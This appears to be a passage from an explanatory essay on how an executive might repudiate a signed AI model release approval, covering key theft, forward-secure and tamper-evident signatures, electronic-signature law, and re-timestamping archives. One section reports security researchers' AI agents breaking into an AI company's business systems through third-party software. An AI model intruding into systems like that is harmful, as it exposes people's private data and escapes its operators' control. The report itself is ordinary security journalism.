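A denial like this is called repudiation. Under rule A the record is invalid without his signature, so by denying it he would admit that the company sold the model for six months without a valid approval. But he may think it better to look careless than to admit that he ignored a safety condition he had signed. The safety officer could use the same excuse if she had approved a release without conditions.

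### Why mathematics cannot settle the question

A thief who has the private key does the same calculation as its owner. Ed25519 adds no fresh randomness when signing, so both would get the same signature for the same text. ML-DSA normally mixes in a random number, so even the owner gets a different signature each time, but nobody can tell from the differences who signed.

In *Addressing the Problem of Undetected Signature Key Compromise*, Just and van Oorschot (1999) study the period between the theft of a key and its discovery. They point out that an adjudicator can't easily distinguish a forgery from a genuine signature whose owner lies about whether or when the key was stolen. The only evidence may be the revocation notice, which usually depends on what the owner reported.

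### A rule for checking a disputed signature

An investigator needs three dates. The outside copy shows the latest time at which the signature could have been made, *s*. The revocation notice, which should also go to an outside holder, has a time of receipt, *r*. The owner supplies the claimed time of the theft, *c*. The check then goes as follows:

1. Check the signature against the key list in force on the record's date, and reject it if it fails.
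2. If nobody outside the company has a dated copy of the signature, treat it as made today.
3. If nobody has revoked the key, accept the signature.
4. If *s* is later than *r*, reject it.
5. If *s* is earlier than *c*, accept it, because even the owner agrees that the key was safe then.
6. If *s* falls between *c* and *r*, mark the signature as disputed and look for other evidence.

Suppose the auditor received record 41, signed by the chief executive, on 4 March. The chief executive's revocation notice arrives on 20 September, and he claims that his key was stolen on 10 February. His signature on record 41 then falls under step 6, as does everything else he signed between the claimed theft and the notice. If he had dated the theft to June, step 5 would have confirmed the signature.

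Late deposits make more signatures disputable. If the auditor had not received record 41 until 31 March, the chief executive could claim that his key was stolen on 15 March, and nobody could prove that he had signed the record before then.

### Revocation that reaches backwards

If a company trusted the signer's claimed date of theft and rejected every signature made after it, any signer could cancel an old approval by choosing an early enough date. If the chief executive claimed that his key was stolen in February and had signed 30 other records since then, he would cancel those too, and the release gate might shut down models that nobody had complained about.

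Under the opposite rule, revocation affects only later signatures. The EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic identification applies this rule to the certificates behind its most trusted signatures. A revoked certificate loses its validity from the moment of revocation, and the provider must publish the revocation within 24 hours of receiving the request.

Treating signatures made before a key is revoked as valid protects people who relied on them, but it can be very unfair to someone whose key really was stolen. Suppose a thief copied the safety officer's key in February and used it in March to approve a model she had never examined. She discovers this in September and reports it the same day, but her revocation comes six months too late. The company's records still show that she approved the model, and she may be blamed for any accident it causes.

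A developer can avoid both problems by deciding who signed separately from whether the model may stay in service. The March record should remain in the archive, marked as disputed, with the owner's claim attached as a signed and dated statement. The statement should explain when and how the owner thinks the theft happened, which makes the story harder to change later.

If the other signers confirm the text, the model could stay in service for ten working days while the offices sign a replacement record. If they can't, the gate should block the model immediately. The chief executive would then have to sign the condition again, openly this time, or take the product off the market.

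### Keys that change and signatures that reveal a copy

Cryptographers have tried to limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge proposed forward-secure signatures in 1997, and Bellare and Miner (1999), in *A forward-secure digital signature scheme*, worked out a formal version. The public key stays the same, but the private key changes at regular intervals:

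1. The device signs March's records with March's private key and includes the period in each signature.
2. At the end of the month, it computes April's key from March's with a function that nobody can practically reverse.
3. It erases March's key.

Bellare and Miner's scheme updates the key by squaring secret numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a large number, the product of two secret primes. If that number were 77, which is 7 × 11, a March secret of 13 would become 15 in April (13² = 169) and 71 in May (15² = 225). A thief who found 71 in May would have to reverse the squaring to forge a signature dated March. This can be done by hand in a few minutes for 77, but it is infeasible for a number with hundreds of digits unless the thief knows the two primes.

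A thief who steals the key in September therefore can't forge a signature for March, but one who stole it in February can apply the same update and sign in March. To disown a March signature, the chief executive only has to claim that the key was stolen before then. He could also save his January key instead of erasing it and publish it in September, after which anyone could forge his signature for any later month. *Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* (2002) raises the possibility that a signer could use his own secret key to repudiate an old document.

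Forward security adds little for a developer that promptly deposits its records with an auditor, because the auditor's copy already prevents backdating. Bellare and Miner's scheme would also be a poor choice today, because a quantum computer could break it by factoring a large number. Hash-based schemes such as XMSS can provide forward security without that weakness.

Gene Itkis's *Cryptographic Tamper Evidence* (2003) instead describes a method meant to reveal that a second copy of the key exists. Roughly, the signing device keeps adding fresh random choices to its key, and its signatures carry traces of them. If a thief copies the key, the two copies then make different choices. Comparing two signatures can then reveal that a forger made one of them, even if the forger had learned every secret in the system, but it may not reveal which one. Itkis proved that the strongest form of this protection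 requires substantial resources, though he also described a weaker form that requires far fewer.

The chief executive could defeat the test by saving a copy of his key in February and signing with it in September. He could then blame the conflicting signatures on a thief. The test could still expose a more careless liar. If all his signatures from February to September fit a single sequence, it is less likely that anyone was using a second copy, although they would also fit if someone had secretly used the executive's own device.

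### A second secret and a daily check

Just and van Oorschot proposed that a signature should count only after an outside service, which they called a trusted register, had confirmed it. In their simplest design, the signer shares a second secret with the register and uses it to compute a code from each signature. The register checks the code and adds its own signature. A thief who has only the private key can't get this confirmation. The second check could also be a phone call.

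Their other design detects a theft by comparing times:

1. The register stores the time of the signer's last signature.
2. With each new signature, the signer sends the time of the previous one.
3. If a thief has used the key in between, the real owner sends a time that doesn't match the register's.

This would warn the owner only the next time he signed, so they added two deadlines. The owner has to check in at least once every *t* hours, and readers wait *t* hours, plus some time for publishing a revocation, before accepting a signature. If the period were 24 hours and the chief executive signed record 41 at noon on 3 March, he would have to check in by noon on 4 March. If someone else had signed it with his key, he would find out before the release. If he checked in and reported nothing, he could hardly claim in September that he hadn't known about the signature.

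A dishonest signer could send the wrong time to make it look as if someone had stolen his key. But he would have to do this within a day of signing, long before the accident gave him a reason to disown the record.

| Method | What it can establish | How a dishonest owner could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-secure signatures | A thief who takes the current key cannot sign for earlier periods | Claim an earlier theft, or keep and leak an old key |
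| Itkis's tamper evidence | Two copies of the key have been signing | Keep a second copy and sign with it |
| Second secret | The signer had both secrets | Claim that the thief took both, or leak both |
| Check-in and waiting period | The owner had a chance to object before the signature counted | Report a false theft before the deadline |

Just and van Oorschot concede that waiting would be impractical for many signatures but consider it suitable for valuable transactions such as mergers. Model releases are similar, since they are infrequent and can usually wait a day. Later work has tried to automate detection. Milner, Cremers and colleagues develop protocols that detect misuse of a secret without false positives and account for malicious participants.

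### What the law requires of the person who denies signing

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, attributes an electronic signature to a person if it was "the act of the person". This can be proved in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure worked. A valid signature from a well-protected device is therefore good evidence against the chief executive, but it isn't conclusive. Meeting notes, his location on 3 March and his emails about the condition could also be evidence. If he gave the device to an assistant and told her to sign for him, the signature would probably count as his act.

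The Act may not apply directly to record 41, because it covers transactions between two or more parties and an internal approval may not count as such a transaction. A court could still weigh the same kinds of evidence.

Under the eIDAS regulation, a "qualified" signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It requires a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider that has checked the signer's identity. This legal effect doesn't establish who used the device, but national rules of evidence partly address that question. Germany's code of civil procedure treats a document with a valid qualified signature as genuine unless facts raise serious doubt about whether the key's owner made the statement. To disown such a signature in Germany, the chief executive would need evidence beyond his own word.

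A strong presumption is hard on honest owners of defective devices. Błaśkiewicz, Kutyłowski and Słowik, in *Signature-in-signature*, warn that the eIDAS model becomes "a deadly trap" once a key leaks through a design fault or a mathematical attack. The concern is realistic, since Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards in November 2017 after researchers found a flaw in how their chips generated keys. Błaśkiewicz and colleagues propose a second safeguard that could still identify the genuine signatures after the main key leaks.

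Section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for US states, requires bank customers who receive a statement to examine it with reasonable promptness and report any unauthorised payments. If a customer doesn't, and the bank loses money as a result, the customer can't recover the payment. A customer who hasn't reported a forgery after a reasonable period of no more than 30 days can also lose protection against later forgeries by the same person. If the bank was careless, it may have to share the loss. But a customer who reports nothing for a year generally loses the right to complain about a forged signature, whether or not the bank was careless.

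### Notices on a second channel

A developer could adopt a similar duty for approval records. As soon as it receives a signed record, the auditor would send the full text to each signer's private phone and address, outside the company's systems. Each signer would have 24 hours to object, and the gate would not release the model until that period ended. Once a month, each signer would also get a list of everything signed with their key and have 30 days to report anything unfamiliar.

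If the chief executive received the notice on 4 March and the monthly lists through August, he would have ignored six or seven warnings before saying anything. Someone who had stolen his signing device would also have needed to intercept all of these messages. The auditor should keep proof of delivery, since otherwise the executive could deny receiving the notice instead of denying that he signed the record.

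A signer who misses the deadline for disowning a signature should face a strong presumption that it is genuine, but should still be allowed to rebut it. The signer may have been in hospital, or the company may have given the auditor an old address. Banking law can set a final cut-off because these disputes are mainly about whether a bank or its customer bears a loss. An accident inquiry has to find out who knew of a danger, and the answer also matters to injured workers who were never part of the company's arrangements.

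For the most dangerous models, a signer's silence is not strong enough confirmation. Each signer should confirm the text by video call with the auditor before it takes effect, which would take perhaps ten minutes per person. The call would also protect honest signers, because someone who had stolen a key would have to impersonate its owner convincingly.

### Whether co-signers make the excuse harder to believe

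If the chief executive alone disowns record 41, the other signers are useful witnesses. The safety officer and the director may remember that he argued about the condition before agreeing to it. If the three met to compare the hashes on their devices, the other two also saw him holding his device. They could say much less if each of the three had signed separately at home.

A thief would also need a reason to sign this record. A competitor or foreign spy would gain nothing by approving a condition that restricts the product's sale. Someone inside the company who wanted a quick release might have had a reason, so the inquiry should look at who could reach the chief executive's device that day.

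If all three signers disown the record, it is very unlikely that their keys were stolen in three separate thefts. On the earlier illustrative figures, a single breach that exposes every key is 125 times more likely than that. Co-signers therefore make the excuse harder to believe only if their keys don't depend on the same systems. If they do, a single intrusion could plausibly explain all three signatures, and the signers could also have agreed to invent that intrusion.

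Using separate administrators, different makes of device and different algorithms would weaken this excuse and make a real breach less likely.

### How believable theft became in 2026

A break-in at a leading AI company now sounds plausible. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, describes how AI agents belonging to researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, entered Anthropic's systems through third-party software. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the agents reached some information in Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems, including meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages. Anthropic said they did not reach source code or model weights.

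An approval record kept as an ordinary business document could easily be stored in systems like these, where an intruder might read or change it. The intruder might also send a convincing message asking for a replacement key. But access to Slack doesn't give anyone a private key that never leaves a separate device. The episode therefore lends more support to a claim that someone tampered with the company's files than to a claim that someone else signed with the chief executive's tablet.

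Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. A real theft in February might have left similar traces. The company should send the signing devices' logs to the auditor and keep them for as long as it keeps the records. Otherwise, by September it may have deleted logs that would support or disprove the claim.

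A higher rate of key theft makes any one claim of theft less suspicious, but most claims might still be false. Imagine 1,000 chief executives in the same position, of whom 2% have had a key stolen. If one thief in 20 used the key to sign the disputed record, and one in ten of the other 980 executives lied about a theft, there would be one honest claim and 98 false ones. If the theft rate rose to 20%, there would be ten honest claims and 80 false ones. These numbers are invented, but most claims remain false even after the increase because few thieves would have any reason to sign this record.

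### Claims that somebody broke the algorithm

If the chief executive signed with Ed25519 or P-256, he can also claim that someone computed his private key from the public key instead of stealing it. No device log or missing tablet could disprove this.

Anthropic wrote in its December statement with OpenAI that the newly found weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The two companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. A signer could therefore argue that somebody else had found the same weakness before March, and an inquiry would have no published attack to test that claim against.

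There is no public evidence that anyone has forged a signature this way. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that US security agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. However, Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may use it for an attack that is faster than it should be but still needs far too much computation to carry out.

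Valsorda suggests that the official wording could describe a barely practical attack that few organisations could afford. Garrett (2026) estimates in *What do we do with keys?* that extracting a private key from a computer's security chip costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking the algorithm costs more than that, an attacker who can get hold of the device would do better to attack the chip. Garrett doesn't know which is cheaper, and nobody has published the cost of breaking the algorithm.

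For a record signed in March 2026, the excuse is possible but very weak. The forger would have needed a secret attack, probably before the AI companies found theirs, and would have used it to add a safety condition to a product approval. The excuse will become more believable for records signed after 2026 if the developer keeps using the old algorithms. On present evidence, it doesn't work for ML-DSA. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's published research, and the joint statement says the undisclosed weaknesses don't affect them.

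int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) asks whether the weakness extends to FROST. If an attacker can compute the group's private key from its public key, splitting it among the three offices gives no protection.

An inquiry should make the chief executive choose one explanation, because each leaves different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A thief took the device | He reported it missing or asked for a replacement | He used the same device until September |
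| Someone signed through his device | Its logs show remote access or altered software | Each signature needed his PIN and touch, and the auditor finds the software intact |
| Someone extracted the key | Experts find a flaw in that model of device | The device was in his possession throughout, and the flaw needs physical access |
| Someone broke the algorithm | An attack was practical by March | He signed with ML-DSA, or confirmed the text to the auditor |

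### Re-signing old records

A developer that has used a weakened algorithm must change its signing devices and protect its old records, and the devices may take longer. Garrett notes that most computer security chips more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. A company with such chips may have to choose between a weaker key in hardware and a stronger one on an ordinary disk. For systems that can't yet use ML-DSA, Valsorda recommends RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the larger P-384 curve, but only as a stopgap.

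Protecting the archive is simpler. The idea is to prove that the old signatures existed before anyone could have forged them:

1. The company collects each record with its signatures, timestamps, revocation notices and the key list in force at the time.
2. It hashes the whole package with a hash function that is still secure.
3. An outside timestamp authority signs the hash and the date with a new algorithm, such as ML-DSA.
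4. The auditor stores the package and the new timestamp.
5. The company repeats the process before the new algorithm becomes weak.

One timestamp can cover thousands of records if the company first combines their hashes into a single one. The Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard from 2007, describes two ways to renew a timestamp. If only its signature algorithm is becoming weak, the authority can timestamp the old timestamp. If the hash function is becoming weak, the company has to hash all the original documents again.

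The package must include the signatures as well as the text. If the auditor had received only the hash of record 41's wording in March, that hash would prove that the condition existed then, but someone who later broke the chief executive's key could still have forged his signature in November.

The new timestamp isn't a new approval, so the original signers don't need to take part. Some will have left, and the chief executive could refuse if he were asked to sign record 41 again after the accident.

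A new timestamp can't repair a record that someone has already forged, so the developer should add one before attacks become practical. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. A developer's archive of approvals is small enough to re-sign in an afternoon, well before the developer has replaced its devices. If it waits until someone publishes an attack, signers will be able to argue that someone forged their signatures before the archive was re-signed.
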